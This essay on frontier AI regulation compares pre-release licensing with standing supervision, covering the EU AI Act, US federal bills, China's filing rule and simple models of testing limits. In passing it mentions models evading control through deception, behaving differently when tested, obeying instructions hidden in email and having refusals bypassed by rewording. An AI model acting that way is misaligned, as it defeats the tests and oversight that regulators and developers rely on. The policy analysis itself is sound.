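# Adaptive regulation and standing regulatory oversight for frontier AI

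## What one-time approval and standing oversight are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that operate a computer for their user. A developer is a company that trains such a model. Governments have taken an interest because a sufficiently capable model could do harm on a scale that ordinary software does not. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, gives examples of dangerous capabilities. A model might help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mount catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

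A state that wants to contain the risks of frontier AI can examine a model once, before release, and decide whether to allow the release. It can also have a regulator monitor the developer and the model for as long as anyone uses the model. Regulators of medicines and aircraft use both approaches to some extent, as do the authorities now starting to regulate AI.

### The main terms

Prior approval, or licensing, is a rule that a company may not release a product, or may not operate at all, until an authority gives permission. For example, the manufacturer of a new medicine runs clinical trials, submits the results to an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and cannot sell the medicine until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

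Certification is a finding that a product meets set requirements at the time of the check. The CE mark on a toy or kettle sold in Europe indicates such a finding. For many products, the manufacturer makes the finding itself and signs a declaration, but an independent body must also examine some riskier products. EU law calls this procedure conformity assessment and the independent body a notified body. The manufacturer only has to show that the product meets existing requirements, so no official decides whether that particular product should go on sale. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI that would certify companies instead of products. Private bodies, under government authority, would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when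 customers misuse their models.

Standing oversight is a regulator's continuing supervision of developers and deployed systems, with powers to obtain information and intervene. For example, a restaurant hygiene inspector can return unannounced and close the kitchen. Because inspectors cannot check everything, product laws often require manufacturers to monitor their products too. The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* calls this post-market monitoring. Providers collect and review experience with their AI systems after release to find anything that needs immediate corrective or preventive action.

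Supervision is a closer form of standing oversight, used mainly in banking. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills identifies two elements. The first is inside information. Supervisors read a bank's internal documents and risk assessments and interview its staff at every level, without having to open a formal investigation. The second is discretion over how to respond, from giving informal guidance to requiring a change in business practice or delaying a product launch. A supervisor can therefore act on a worrying pattern before anyone has written a rule against it.

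Wills thinks this suits a field where firms know more than the government does and the technology moves quickly. He also acknowledges that discretion can become arbitrary, that firms may not know how to comply, and that supervisors may become deferential towards an industry that could pay them far more. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on his work, also treats finance as the more instructive comparison, although nuclear power more obviously resembles catastrophic AI risk.

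In adaptive regulation, rule-makers expect to revise the rules themselves, and plan in advance what evidence, date or event will start a revision. The International Building Code, on which most American local building codes are based, comes out in a new edition every three years. The EU AI Act takes a modest version of this approach by requiring the European Commission to keep the Act's list of banned practices under review. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers pointed to the spread of "nudification" apps since they had adopted the original text.

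A regulator can monitor continuously while applying fixed rules. Adapting rules to new evidence without continuous monitoring is harder, because somebody has to collect that evidence.

### Can alignment be finished?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. How long a state must keep overseeing the system depends partly on whether that work can ever be finished.

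People who hold the risk-management view think AI misbehaviour cannot be solved permanently, at least in the sense that matters to a regulator. They treat it much as airlines treat engine failure. Engineers reduce the risk, measure what is left and respond when it changes, but nobody expects to declare flight safety solved. Anderljung and colleagues did not use the term, but their account of the technical problems fits this view. Developers struggle to specify precisely what they want a deep-learning model to do and to ensure that it does so. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and users get round the refusals by rewording the requests. Attackers hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant treats them as commands from its owner. Their white paper described reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved problem, though someone may yet solve it.

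The rival view is that alignment is a hard problem with a solution, and that once researchers find it, they could verify that a particular model embodies it. Formal verification gives this view some support, since engineers already prove mathematically that certain chips and small programs meet their specifications, and some researchers hope to extend the method to AI. No developer has produced such a proof for a frontier model.

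If a developer could prove a model safe before release, the authority would need the skill to check the proof and the power to refuse release without one. Its oversight could end there. But if some risk always remains, and changes with how people use the model, someone has to keep receiving reports, notice when the risk changes, and be able to make the developer respond.

These positions are closer in practice than they sound. A proof covers only what someone thought to specify, and harm often depends on circumstances that nobody can see during development. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is helpful for a company's internal communications but harmful when a propagandist uses it to spread disinformation. A model that does what its user wants could pass any test of alignment and still help the propagandist. Solving alignment would therefore weaken the case for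 standing oversight but not remove it. Early checks are also still useful under the risk-management view. Aviation authorities, for example, certify an aircraft design before passengers board and continue to monitor the fleet afterwards.

### Why AI models strain a single check

Checks before release work best for products that don't change afterward and are used by the people their makers expected, so such checks are poorly suited to AI models.

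Much of what a model can do is discovered only after release, because the range of possible tasks is too wide for testers to cover and millions of inventive users try new things. Anderljung and colleagues describe how users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Years after the release of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a previously undocumented way. A worse problem is that models can behave differently in tests than in deployment, which makes the test results misleading. These examples date from 2023 or earlier and don't show how often testers miss something important, but they do show that a careful developer can release a model without knowing everything it does.

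Customers also fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, and connect it to search engines, calculators and programs that operate a mouse and keyboard. Each addition can make the whole system more capable, even if the underlying model stays the same. An authority that has tested a model only as a chatbot therefore knows rather little about what it can do with a web browser when left to work unattended overnight.

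Developers also revise their models often, sometimes without changing the product name. A regulator that relies on a single check must either repeat it for every version or accept that its finding applies to an earlier version. It must also decide which changes are big enough to require a new check, and a small adjustment in training can matter more than a new version number.

Copying creates a different problem, because a drug company can ask pharmacies to send boxes back, but nobody can recall a model file from thousands of private computers. A trained model consists of weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to receive. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights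 on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

Late discoveries, new tools and updates are reasons to keep watching a model after release, but weights that nobody can recall are a reason for a stricter check beforehand, because oversight that starts after release can only limit the damage. Even a check at release can come too late, since thieves may take the weights before then and the developer may already be using the model internally. One merit of supervision, according to Wills, is that supervisors could see this internal use.

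Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover development, release and the period after release. They considered licensing and a supervisory authority as ways to enforce safety standards, and thought voluntary certification alone would probably fall short. Some proposals combine approval before release with oversight afterwards. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an online essay, proposes letting a regulator block a release that fails an independent audit and requiring incident reports after release.

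### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses both methods, but mostly applies them to different things. It distinguishes AI systems, which are finished applications, from the general-purpose models they are built on. The Act calls the company that places either on the market its "provider".

The first track covers high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or biometric identification. Others are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself, and only biometric systems can currently require a notified body. After this certification, the provider must still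 monitor the system and report incidents that meet the Act's threshold for seriousness.

The EU AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. No authority approves these models before release, but their providers have continuing duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, every provider must document its model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

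The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties on models. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The European Union's amending regulation also gives it sole charge of two kinds of systems: those whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. So a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model generally falls to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model falls to a national authority. Some systems are exempt from the same-provider rule and stay with national authorities, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and products under EU safety law. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

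The AI Office will be responsible for both assessment before sale and enforcement afterwards for some high-risk systems. These are the systems under its supervision that need an outside assessor. Notified bodies carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf.

The duties take effect in stages. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments.

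| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices; measures to build staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes; machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
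| Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems that Annex III lists by use | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the model track is in operation, but the high-risk track is not, because lawmakers postponed it. While negotiators were still working on the amendments, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* observed that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers. The Office began to use those powers days after what an industry association called "the first autonomous intrusion on record". The association, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, complained of Europe's silence about the intrusion.

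### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025 that rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and neither state requires developers to get permission before release. Congress is considering bills, and such plans can be hard to classify as either approval or oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one proposed framework, under which every frontier model would have to be evaluated before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, would do the evaluation. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The paper concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the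 staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

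## Choosing between approval before release and oversight after it

A review that cannot stop a release, like the one proposed for CAISI, leaves the release decision with the developer. Licensing moves that decision to the state, and the developer and its customers must wait while officials decide. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mostly on how much a review before release can find and how quickly a regulator could stop a harmful model after release.

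### The case for approval first

The problems Anderljung and colleagues described, such as unexpected abilities, misuse and copying, all become harder to deal with after release, which is the main reason for checking models before release. They thought licensing might cover training as well as release. They did not claim to know the right design, and they worried about both overregulation and governments moving too slowly.

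Under their proposal, a risk assessment could lead to unrestricted release, release with extra safeguards or no release, and the developer would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged. Because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, they advised regulators to assume that any next-generation model at the leading edge could be. A licensing law based on that advice would also cover many harmless models.

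Commercial pressure is another reason to take the decision away from developers. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, discusses plans by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to sell shares to the public. It cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Unlike a public authority, a company with those bills to pay has a strong reason to keep releasing models, even if its own safety researchers recommend a pause.

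### How far the comparison with medicines holds

People who want licensing for AI often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what the FDA's system consists of and whether it would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

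Testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. The regulator can set rules for tests because companies need its permission, and companies run more tests because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers would probably have the same incentive, because their customers mostly want the newest model.

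Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions such a system needs to work. Regulators can identify the product, which is a molecule, and the companies behind it. They can see when a company runs a trial. Developing and selling a drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. Reviewers have established ways of measuring the risks, and there are few enough companies to track. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may even depend on the industry having few firms, although they acknowledge that nobody has proved this.

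Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so an authority would know whom to watch. It would know much less about their internal tests, or about models they already use in-house, unless the law made the companies disclose that information.

Other conditions look worse, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit AI. The product is harder to define, because a molecule stays the same after approval but a model can acquire new tools, instructions and training. A licence covering only the weights would ignore much of what makes a deployed system dangerous, but licensing every system that companies build on the weights could leave the authority with thousands of applications. Several companies may also share the work, with one training a model, another fine-tuning it and a third selling it to the public. Drug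 law handles a similar problem by making one company, the sponsor, responsible for the application, even if another company discovered the molecule. An AI law could do the same, but the sponsor would need to know what the other companies were doing.

A harder problem is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from situations in which nobody can assign odds. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have measurements and statistics for that damage. Nobody has such statistics for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same gap in a proposed federal framework it reviewed in June 2026, whose severe-risk evaluations, audits and comparable transparency reports depended on methods that did not yet exist.

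Harm from AI can also spread from person to person or system to system. A bad drug usually hurts the patient who takes it, and a clinical trial counts injuries among its participants. A model that helps someone write a computer virus harms people who have never used the model, so a trial among willing users would miss the damage. Some biological medicines also carry a risk of infection, but Carpenter and Ezell note that specialists often know which warning signs to look for.

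Despite these problems, they do not reject approval for AI. They recommend first experimenting with other kinds of regulation and improving the tests, since both could solve some of the problems they identify. That order is sensible, but it does little to help a government that has to decide about a powerful model before the tests are ready.

### What a clean test record proves

Even good tests have a limit that comes from arithmetic, as an invented example illustrates.

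**Illustration 1.** Suppose that a model fails dangerously with probability p each time someone uses it, and that testers run n tests without seeing a failure. If the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if its chance is below 5 per cent, so they find the highest p that would not make the clean record surprising by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and it is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

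After 10,000 tests with no dangerous failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that result is compatible with up to 3,000 dangerous failures a day. Testers would need 30 million tests with no dangerous failures to lower the bound to one a day.

The true rate might still be zero. The bound only describes what the tests have failed to rule out.

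Use after release reveals rare failures much faster than testing before it. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of showing even one failure, while 10 million uses on the first day would produce about ten. Somebody still has to notice and report those failures, and if each one is a catastrophe, learning about it quickly does little to help.

The assumptions also make the tests look more reliable than they are, because some users will try to break the model and some models behave differently when they detect a test. But testers don't have to choose prompts at random. A red team, a group of specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, might find a serious flaw in fifty attempts that thousands of ordinary prompts would miss. Approval before release can therefore be useful even though no practical number of tests would prove a model safe.

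### When a gate is worth the delay

For a state that already oversees models after release, also requiring approval before release makes sense only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

**Illustration 2.** Let b be the chance that a new model has a serious defect, and q the share of such defects that the gate catches. Let h be the harm that a defect causes per day, T the number of days until existing oversight stops it, and c the cost of the delay. The gate pays when

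b × q × h × T > c.

If b = 0.05, q = 0.5 and h = €10 million, the expected gain is €250,000 for every day the defect would otherwise have gone uncorrected. The example assumes that delaying the release costs €20 million. The table also shows the result if the gate catches only one defect in twenty.

| Days until oversight stops the harm (T) | Expected gain if q = 0.5 | Expected gain if q = 0.05 |
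|---|---|---|
| 30 | €7.5 million | €0.75 million |
| 80 | €20 million | €2 million |
| 365 | about €91 million | about €9 million |

With the better tests, the gate saves more money than it costs if oversight takes longer than 80 days to stop the harm, and it is well worth the money if oversight takes a year. With the poor tests, the gate loses money even if the harm continues for a year. Investing in faster oversight therefore weakens the case for a gate, while investing in better tests strengthens it.

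The formula leaves some things out. Developers who expect an examination may take more care, which would lower b, and this could matter more than the defects officials catch. A developer that releases a new version every month would incur c each time, although a small update should also carry a smaller b. An authority that has approved a model might relax and respond more slowly to later warnings, which would lengthen T.

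### Irreversible harm and open weights

Multiplying a daily harm by a number of days makes sense only if someone can stop the harm. A pathogen that a model helped to design would do its damage even if the developer switched the model off the next morning. In that case, the calculation should use the whole expected loss from a defect instead of the daily harm. With the same b and q, a gate that costs €20 million in delay pays for itself once that loss exceeds €800 million, however quickly the regulator responds. Legislators worry about losses of that size. The bill text of July 2026 published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

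Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect through T, because nobody can recall them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours, but once the weights are published, T does not end until people lose interest in the model or find defences against it. A state could reasonably require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, while letting the developer offer the same model through a chatbot under ordinary oversight.

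Such a rule would have drawbacks. Outside researchers use open weights to study how models work, and small companies use them to avoid depending on a large supplier. A national licence also doesn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that anyone with an internet connection can download.

### Rules before harm or liability after it

A state could also let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between this approach and safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

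Shavell's first consideration was whether companies or officials know more about the risks. If companies do, liability has the advantage, because companies can choose their own precautions. This counts against detailed rules for AI, where developers know far more than governments, but less against supervision, which gives officials access to what the companies know.

Rules have an advantage when companies could cause more damage than they can pay for. A company that could cause €50 billion of damage but owns only €5 billion in assets has little financial reason to worry about the other €45 billion. The Common Dreams opinion piece applies this reasoning to catastrophes that threaten humanity. It argues that nobody can compensate the victims, so only licensing, testing before deployment and the power to halt would help.

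Rules are also better when companies are likely to escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know that AI contributed to their injury, or may not be able to show which model a fraudster used. Some harm is spread so thinly over so many people that none has a reason to sue.

Liability usually costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. The difference would be smaller for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to inspect.

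Two of Shavell's reasons for acting before harm occurs thus apply fairly well to severe AI risks, though he thought society would often do best to act both before and after. His argument doesn't specifically support licensing, since a law that requires safety measures and fines companies that neglect them also applies before harm occurs.

### Delay and incumbents

Critics of licensing say that delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. A patient who would benefit from a better diagnostic tool goes without it for each month that approval takes. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful product but rarely for delaying a useful one, so they have reason to be too cautious.

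The best-known evidence comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a 1962 US law that made drug companies prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law passed, and Peltzman concluded that the law had cost patients more than it had saved them. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the fall the law caused.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden of drug approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A developer that would have run the same tests anyway loses only the extra waiting time. Legislators can limit that time with a deadline, but must then decide what happens when the authority misses it. If the model may go on sale, an understaffed authority ends up approving models it has not examined. If the model must wait, staff shortages delay everyone. An approval requirement that covers every update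 would also delay safety fixes, so a sensible rule would exempt them.

One objection to approval before release is that an expensive application hurts a newcomer more than a company with a large legal department. Established companies can also help write the tests and may design them around their own products. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government authority to block models that it judges unsafe after independent testing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Critics can see this as a responsible developer asking for limits or as a market leader asking for protection from competitors, and both could be true.

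Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 as having requirements that depend on a developer's size. Training a frontier model is also already so expensive that application costs may not be what keeps most newcomers out. These points don't fully answer the objection, particularly if Carpenter and Ezell are right that approval works best with few firms, because a regulator could come to find a concentrated industry convenient.

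### What happened to approved medicines

The FDA's record gives some idea of how many safety problems a well-established approval process misses. In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32 per cent) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events comprised 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug label) and 59 public safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

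Most of the 71 drugs stayed on the market with better instructions, so later oversight mainly changed how doctors used them. These events don't mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of new medicines. The study can't show how much harm review before approval prevented, because it left out drugs that the FDA rejected or that companies abandoned after poor trials. It also missed any danger that nobody had noticed, because it counted only official actions.

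The study shows that substantial risks can emerge after approval even when the product stays the same, the reviewers have decades of experience and companies have run formal trials. AI models have none of these advantages, so an AI regulator has at least as much reason to keep checking for risks after approval. The study does not show that a third of approved AI models would turn out to have safety problems.

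The delay before problems appeared is more worrying for AI, because developers may replace a model within a year. A monitoring system that took four years to find a defect would often find it after the model had been retired. By then, the developer might have trained several successors with the same defect.

Downing's team also found more safety events among drugs that received accelerated approval and among those the FDA approved close to a legal deadline. This is only a correlation, and drugs for serious diseases, which often qualify for accelerated approval, may be riskier anyway. It is still a reason to be careful about using tight deadlines to reduce delay.

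### Three federal bills

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed several ways to combine approval before release with oversight afterward. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compared the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

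| | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Rule for a new model | No release without approval | No binding federal safety standards, but government can block a dangerous model | Must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
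| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, a September essay written before he introduced the bill, Schiff (2026) endorsed independent monitors inside AI companies and said a law should require them. His bill combines the continuing access such monitors would have with a requirement for approval before release.

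SAFE AI comes close to licensing because it would require government testing before a company deployed a model, even for internal use, and would let officials refuse release based on the results. That fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. Covering internal use matters because a developer can use a model in its own research months before customers see it. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues believe would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

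In November, a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasised incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. Jacobs described the proposal as a floor for state laws and said it was designed to adapt as the technology changes. Maloy stressed that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

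FRONTIER relies most on oversight and least on approval. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July required every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has since changed the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, a Republican, had not signed on to the changes.

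The treatment of state laws in federal AI proposals has changed quickly. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The proposal Trahan summarized in November would keep state laws that offer more protection and override weaker ones, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

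Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

### Federal review in practice

Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This suggests that developers already need permission, but no federal law requires it.

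The US government has reviewed some models before release for several years. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers of certain powerful models to report their test results to the government but gave officials no power to block a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Separately, in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, test major new models before and after release. The institute examined versions of both companies' models that year.

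In mid-2026, ArcaMax reported that Trump had signed an order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In *United States*, a legal overview from late November, Tam still described the administration's approach as largely voluntary and industry-led, citing a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as examples.

Developers may treat federal review as a step they cannot skip even though it is voluntary, which is probably what the Transformer article means. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears new legislation, may not want to release a model over officials' objections. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It evidently expects them to comply.

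A developer can still decline a voluntary review, or release a model after a bad one, without breaking a federal licensing rule. MONITOR would make both illegal. It would also give developers more protection, because a statutory decision normally comes with criteria, reasons and a chance to challenge it in court, whereas an official who discourages a release in a private telephone call provides none of these.

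### China's filing rule

China already reviews some AI services before their public release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services available to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they open a chatbot to the public. The Measures don't apply to models that companies and research institutes develop or use without offering them to the Chinese public.

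China's cybersecurity standards committee set out what companies have to test in a technical document published in February 2024. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests its model on at least 1,000 drawn from it. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses questions it should refuse and doesn't refuse too many harmless ones. The list of unacceptable content includes discrimination and violations of privacy, but it begins with threats to "core socialist values", so political censorship is a central purpose of the system.

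By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them that year. This is evidence that a state can require approval before release for hundreds of AI services without halting its industry. It is much weaker evidence that such a requirement can contain catastrophic risk. A model could give acceptable answers to 90 per cent of a thousand questions and still help someone attack a power station, and a developer could use a dangerous model internally without filing.

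### Licences that change with the evidence

A dynamic licence is a permission whose terms change as the regulator learns more. The regulator might first allow a developer to use a model internally, then to offer it to a small group of vetted customers, and then to the public. Each stage would produce evidence for the next decision. The regulator could narrow the permission if later evidence was less favourable.

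Limited release would help with the problem in the first illustration. Customers who together made 100,000 requests a day would encounter a one-in-a-million failure about once every ten days, whereas 10,000 tests would probably miss it. Fewer people would be exposed in the meantime than in a full release. However, the customers would have to resemble the eventual public, and vetted companies are not the users most likely to misuse a model.

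European drug regulators already use a version of this method. They can give a medicine for an unmet medical need a conditional authorisation on less complete data than usual. The authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the company must complete further studies. The FDA's accelerated approval works in a similar way, but the follow-up trials can run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that companies had not finished the required trials for 104 of 278 accelerated approvals, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A company that is already selling its product has less reason to hurry, and an agency that wants to withdraw the product has to take it away from patients who depend on it.

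An AI licence could avoid some of this by expiring automatically unless the developer supplies the evidence, but the licence period would have to suit the technology. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold public charters and renew them every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A ten-year term might suit a judgement about a company's ownership and management, but a developer could release dozens of models in that time. Jayapal's framework would deal with this by requiring separate federal approval for high-risk systems.

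Amodei's November proposals include a much shorter interval, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced successors. Like a staged licence, this wait would let people learn about a model before it had its largest effects, but only if someone used the time to examine it.

Dynamic licences would give the authority more work than a single approval, since officials would have to read new evidence and make several decisions about each model. The method also depends on the authority being able to reverse its decisions. Publishing the weights would therefore have to be the last stage, with the strictest check, because no later change to the licence could undo the release.

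## Deciding who is covered and when duties begin

Licensing and continuing oversight both require rules on who has each duty and when it begins. The manufacturer of a kettle is responsible from the day it goes on sale. These questions are harder to settle for frontier AI, because other companies build products on a developer's model, and the developer may use the model internally before selling it.

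### The model, its use or the company

Legislators can attach duties to a model, to particular uses of it, or to the company that develops it.

Laws that cover models usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this connection is weakening. Their example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill with a compute threshold. OpenAI made heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and o1 did better the longer it worked on a question. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's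 threshold.

Rules about models also miss dangers that arise elsewhere in the company. A foreign government could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous information about pathogens and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a separate review, yet the two could be dangerous together.

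Rules about how AI is used work best when the harm depends on the setting, as with software that screens job applicants. They work badly for a model that learned during training to deceive people, because the customer is unlikely to detect the problem. They can also apply very broadly. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill to mean that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

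Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose entity-based regulation, in which the law covers companies. They compare frontier developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has already left the factory isn't affected by its manufacturer's later failures. Their sample rule uses an illustrative threshold, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

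A spending rule of this kind spares small companies and lets officials concentrate on a handful of large ones. It also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, which they would have if duties began only when they discovered one.

### Evasion and small developers

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as banking regulation's tests for common control, and that a suspicious reorganisation would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Their argument is good for subsidiaries but weaker for partnerships. California's law, for example, adds together the revenue of "affiliates", which it defines by control. An investor that supplies most of a laboratory's money and computers without controlling it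 would not count as an affiliate.

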